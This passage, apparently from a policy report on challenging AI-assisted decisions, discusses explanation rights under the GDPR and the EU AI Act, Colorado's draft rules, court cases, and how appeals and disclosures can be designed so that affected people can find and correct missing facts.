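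How blame is split between the company and the vendor depends on documents outside the interface record, such as the contract, the specifications and any earlier complaints. If the vendor had warned the company about the missing column, the company's managers would carry most of the blame. If the company had asked for the column and the vendor had refused, the vendor would carry more of it, though the managers would still have to explain why they kept using the software.

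Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility also includes giving reasons to the people a decision affects. Even if everyone involved has a good excuse, the tenant is still entitled to an explanation, and the company is in a far better position to give one than the employee who pressed "Approve".

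## What can the affected person find out and challenge?

In the lease example, the tenant obtained the company's data and saw at once that it didn't show that the maintenance department had cleared them. The employee could not have learned this from the screen. Affected people often know something about their own case that the reviewer doesn't, but this helps them only if they can find out what the decision was based on and get the missing fact to someone with the power to change the result.

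### Grounds that a person can check

Kerry Thornhill's October 2026 comment to the Colorado Department of Law, summarised in Contestability, shows what a useful reason looks like. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that it considered her "employment information", but that is only a category of data and gives her nothing to investigate. If she learns that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can check that. She might object that the record omits a job, that the employer should have counted her night-shift work, or that four months in a demanding post don't show what the employer inferred from them.

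Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the lease record, the system's principal factors were "violation history, late payment", but the employee's typed reason was that one of three violations was serious. A tenant who learned only the system's factors might spend weeks disputing the late payment, even though the employee had based the decision on the leak.

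For government decisions in the United States, Stanford CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* argues that the Constitution already requires much of this, including a notice that the person can understand. Colorado's rules would extend something similar to private companies. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft gave deployers 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the roles of the system and any human reviewers, and to state the principal reasons specifically rather than refer generally to internal policies. Deployers would also have to explain more if they had relied on a risk score or on incomplete information. But a company can disclose only the gaps it knows about, and the lease company didn't know that its information was incomplete.

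SIFMA's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules* (2026) proposes replacing some reviews with a statement of the criteria. Under that proposal, the applicant would learn that the job required twelve months' experience, but not that her record showed four. If she guessed that the record was wrong, she could use her separate right to correct the data, but she would have nobody to tell that the night shift should have counted.

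### What an explanation leaves undone

The person needs the grounds for the decision, the material they are based on, a way to submit missing information, and a reviewer who can change the decision. Thornhill adds protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending. Without this protection, a tenant who wins after four months may find someone else living in the flat.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The researchers asked them to imagine that a risk-scoring system, which Amsterdam had designed but not deployed, had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. Participants wanted to discuss the information with officials and with outsiders such as legal advisers. They also wanted support from the city and from other people in the same position, and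 to know who was responsible for what.

Yurrita and colleagues separate explanations, which describe how someone reached a decision, from justifications, which show that the decision fits a rule or standard. In an invented example, a city explains that it flagged a flat because guests stayed there for 40 nights, and justifies a fine by citing a limit of 30. The owner may accept the count but reply that the guests on 15 of those nights were relatives who paid nothing. The explanation alone would not give the owner that argument, because the argument depends on the purpose of the limit.

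Some people can't use even a good explanation to challenge a decision. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, which describes research on public services in the United States and India, reports that marginalised people needed to know why they had been turned down, but that this was not enough because some were afraid to contest a decision and others had no access to legal knowledge. A migrant who will need a visa from the same ministry next year has an obvious reason not to contest its decision.

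### The €10 phone contract

The leading European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The customer, called CK in the court papers, had failed an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her, including her score, indicated very good credit standing. Checking that information would have revealed nothing to contest, even though she had been refused the contract.

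The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment established that the GDPR gives people like Thornhill's applicant a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them state their view of an automated decision and contest it. Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Thornhill's applicant, the explanation could be a single sentence stating that she would have passed with twelve months on her record.

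The word "actually" matters because CK's information didn't match her outcome. Brandes describes this problem of fidelity, in which a record looks complete but isn't true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed a test in which the agency would disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The agency would also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the formula didn't reproduce those scores, she would know the explanation was false.

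That list could reveal other people's finances, and the agency regarded its method as a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that objects on such grounds must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did. This compromise is sensible, but a judge who reads the formula in private may confirm that the agency applied it correctly without noticing that it used an old address, which CK would have spotted immediately.

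The process is also slow. CK won a final ruling in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later, and the court in Vienna then still had to decide what the agency must hand over.

### Does the right reach the reviewer's screen?

The explanation that CK won covers what a system did with her data, not what a human reviewer saw. If a loan officer had made a real decision after looking at her score, the lender could argue that it owed her no such explanation, because the decision was not solely automated.

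The GDPR also gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, whoever made the decision. The disability claimant could use this right to request both the interview transcript and the AI summary. Comparing them would show her that the summary left out her day in bed. She still wouldn't know whether the caseworker had the transcript on screen. In 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank (C-579/21), the Court of Justice held that a person can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but normally not which employees did so. She might therefore learn that someone opened her file on the day of the refusal, but probably not which page they reached.

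Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them. The right therefore still applies when a caseworker signs the decision. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

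An honest account of the system's role in the lease refusal would mention that the employee saw "do not renew" before any evidence, and the main elements of the decision would include the leak. But a deployer could write only that "a system assessed your case and a member of staff made the final decision", and nothing in the Article expressly requires it to disclose the case packet or an interface record. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes a stricter view in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If regulators agree, the deployer's sentence would clearly be inadequate.

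Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation, but concluded that the new right could still be useful. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it is probably most useful for decisions that a person makes with AI advice.

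| Right | How the system worked | What the reviewer saw | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, explanation of an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied | Not covered | An authority or court weighs them against the person's right |
| GDPR, copy of personal data | Not covered | Data about the person, but not how the screen displayed it | May limit the copy, but can't justify withholding everything |
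| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the decision | Perhaps, as part of that role or the "main elements" | Not mentioned, but other laws may restrict the right |

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold what the reviewer saw than to withhold a formula. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argues that Colorado's disclosures should explain decisions without exposing model weights or proprietary details of the system. A deployer could accept that limit and still tell the tenant that the employee opened the violations list but had no maintenance letter. The tenant would then know to send the letter, and the disclosure would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

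### Reasons that arrive later

A deployer that kept no record of what the reviewer saw has to explain the decision from memory or from the file as it stands now. In administrative cases, American courts have long been suspicious of explanations given after the fact. The U.S. Supreme Court restated this principle in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a dispute over DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children.

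In September 2017 the acting homeland security secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme, giving as her only reason that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, gave further reasons, including the importance of sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons, because an agency must defend its action "based on the reasons it gave when it acted". An agency may later elaborate on its original reason, but to rely on a new one it must make a new decision and follow the procedure for doing so.

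The government objected that a new decision would be a useless formality. The Court answered that the rule lets people respond to the real reasons in time, gives them confidence that those reasons aren't just convenient arguments for court, and saves everyone from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule restricted only what an agency's lawyers could argue, but the majority held that the problem was reasons given too late, whoever gave them.

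Without a record of what the interface showed the caseworker, it is hard to tell whether an agency is elaborating on its original reasons or inventing new ones. Suppose the refusal letter in the disability case cites "insufficient evidence of limited mobility". When the claimant appeals, the agency adds that the caseworker considered the whole transcript and gave more weight to the walk to the shop. If the packet contained only the AI summary, this is a new and false reason, but it looks like permissible elaboration. The caseworker might even believe it after reading the transcript to prepare for the appeal. Canadian applicants face a similar difficulty because IRCC has not kept Chinook's working notes.

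The rule in *Regents* binds American federal agencies, so it doesn't help someone refused by a private landlord or employer. Public bodies elsewhere have related duties. Brandes notes that EU institutions must disclose their reasoning clearly, and that when an Australian statute requires written reasons, officials must set out their findings on the important facts and refer to the evidence for them. The Australian requirement would be especially useful here, because a caseworker who has to cite evidence for "can walk to the shop" must cite either the transcript or the summary, and the claimant can then see which was cited.

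Even a person who wins on this ground may gain little, because the agency can refuse again with better reasons. It must, however, give those reasons while the person can still answer them.

### When the appeal opens the same packet

An appeal repeats the first error if the second reviewer gets the same incomplete material. For example, an agency might wrongly refuse 100 people, with the deciding fact missing from the packet in 50 of the cases. If the first reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors that the packet reveals, 30 people get the right decision. If the other 70 appeal, a second reviewer who is just as good and fully independent, but has the same packet, will correct 12 more. That leaves 58 people wrongly refused, including all 50 with the missing fact, whom further reviewers could not help without new material.

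If the second reviewer gets the missing facts and again catches 60 per cent, they will correct 42 of the 70 appeals. Even a perfect reviewer with the old packet would correct only 20, so in this example supplying the missing facts helps the appellants more than improving the reviewer could.

The second reviewer is also unlikely to be independent if the screen shows the first decision, since people defer to advice from humans as well as from AI. On appeal, the reviewer may see an AI recommendation to refuse and a colleague's agreement with it, although the colleague may simply have copied the AI.

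A fresh review should therefore start with the primary evidence and whatever the appellant has added. The reviewer also needs a list of everything in the deployer's files that wasn't in the original packet, and the time and authority to request those items. It makes sense to hide the AI output and the first decision until the reviewer has recorded a provisional view, although the heart-sound experiment suggests that this does little by itself. The reviewer must eventually see both, because the appellant may be disputing something in them. An interface record then helps the reviewer see whether the first decision failed because a document was missing or because of a judgement that others might share.

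The appellant may be the best person to check the packet. In the disability case, the claimant remembers what she told the interviewer, so if the agency sent her the summary, she could quickly see that it left out half her sentence.

### What job seekers prefer

People seem to want human involvement for more than correcting mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers from an online panel to make eight choices, each between two hypothetical hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether it included an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection, and an independent bias audit.

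| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |
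| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 points |

Job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. If they wanted re-review only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when errors were common, but they valued it almost equally at the lowest and highest error rates. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with people valuing such procedures partly for their own sake. This evidence is not conclusive, because participants knew only that a re-review was available, not how well it worked, and they faced no real rejection.

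The second row of the table is slightly worrying, because participants valued having AI screen first almost as much as having a human decide every case. When AI screens first, the human chooses only among the applicants who passed, so a person whom the AI wrongly rejects gets no human decision. Participants saw only the description "AI screens applicants first, human decides", and some may not have realised what that meant for applicants who failed the screening.

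Wang and colleagues also cite research in which people judged a procedure fairer when they were allowed to speak, even if it was too late to change the decision. A deployer could exploit this by offering a courteous appeal in which the reviewer sees the same packet and confirms the result. Appellants might leave reasonably satisfied, so satisfaction surveys are a poor test of whether appeals work. Another study cited by Wang and colleagues found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who conducted it.

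### Few people appeal

Appeals can correct only the decisions that people contest. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites Myers West's survey of people whose content or accounts social media platforms had restricted. Of these, 245 had not appealed, and some said they didn't know how or didn't expect a reply. Others never learn that there is anything to appeal. For instance, the Colorado General Assembly exempted tools that only summarise or route information, so a person may get no notice that a summary shaped the decision.

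Reliable figures on appeals and reversals in AI-assisted systems would help, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a deployer refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly, and 20 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A perfect review would reverse 100 of the 575 appeals, or 17 per cent. Only 5 per cent of all refusals were wrong, but a critic might take 17 per cent as the overall error rate. The 400 wrongly refused people who did not appeal would still have the wrong decision, although the deployer could say it had corrected every error brought to its attention. To estimate how many such errors remained, it would have to review a random sample of the uncontested refusals.

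Disclosure can also harm some people and help others cheat. If a neighbour reported the tenant's supposed violations, a full copy of the packet could identify that neighbour. If an agency reveals that it checks every payment above £10,000, it will probably receive more claims for £9,900. IRCC gives a similar reason for keeping its investigation keywords secret. These are good reasons to black out a name or withhold a detection rule, but they rarely justify withholding what the agency recorded about the person's own life. The claimant already knows what she said in the interview, so a copy of the summary would do little to help her commit fraud.

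The agency could send every claimant their interview summary before deciding the claim and allow a week for corrections. This would reach people who would never appeal, and they would not have to understand the AI or accuse anyone of a mistake. It would delay every claim by up to a week, and some claimants would need a translation or a telephone call. A caseworker should still check the transcript when nobody replies, since a claimant who spends most of the day in bed may not open the letter.
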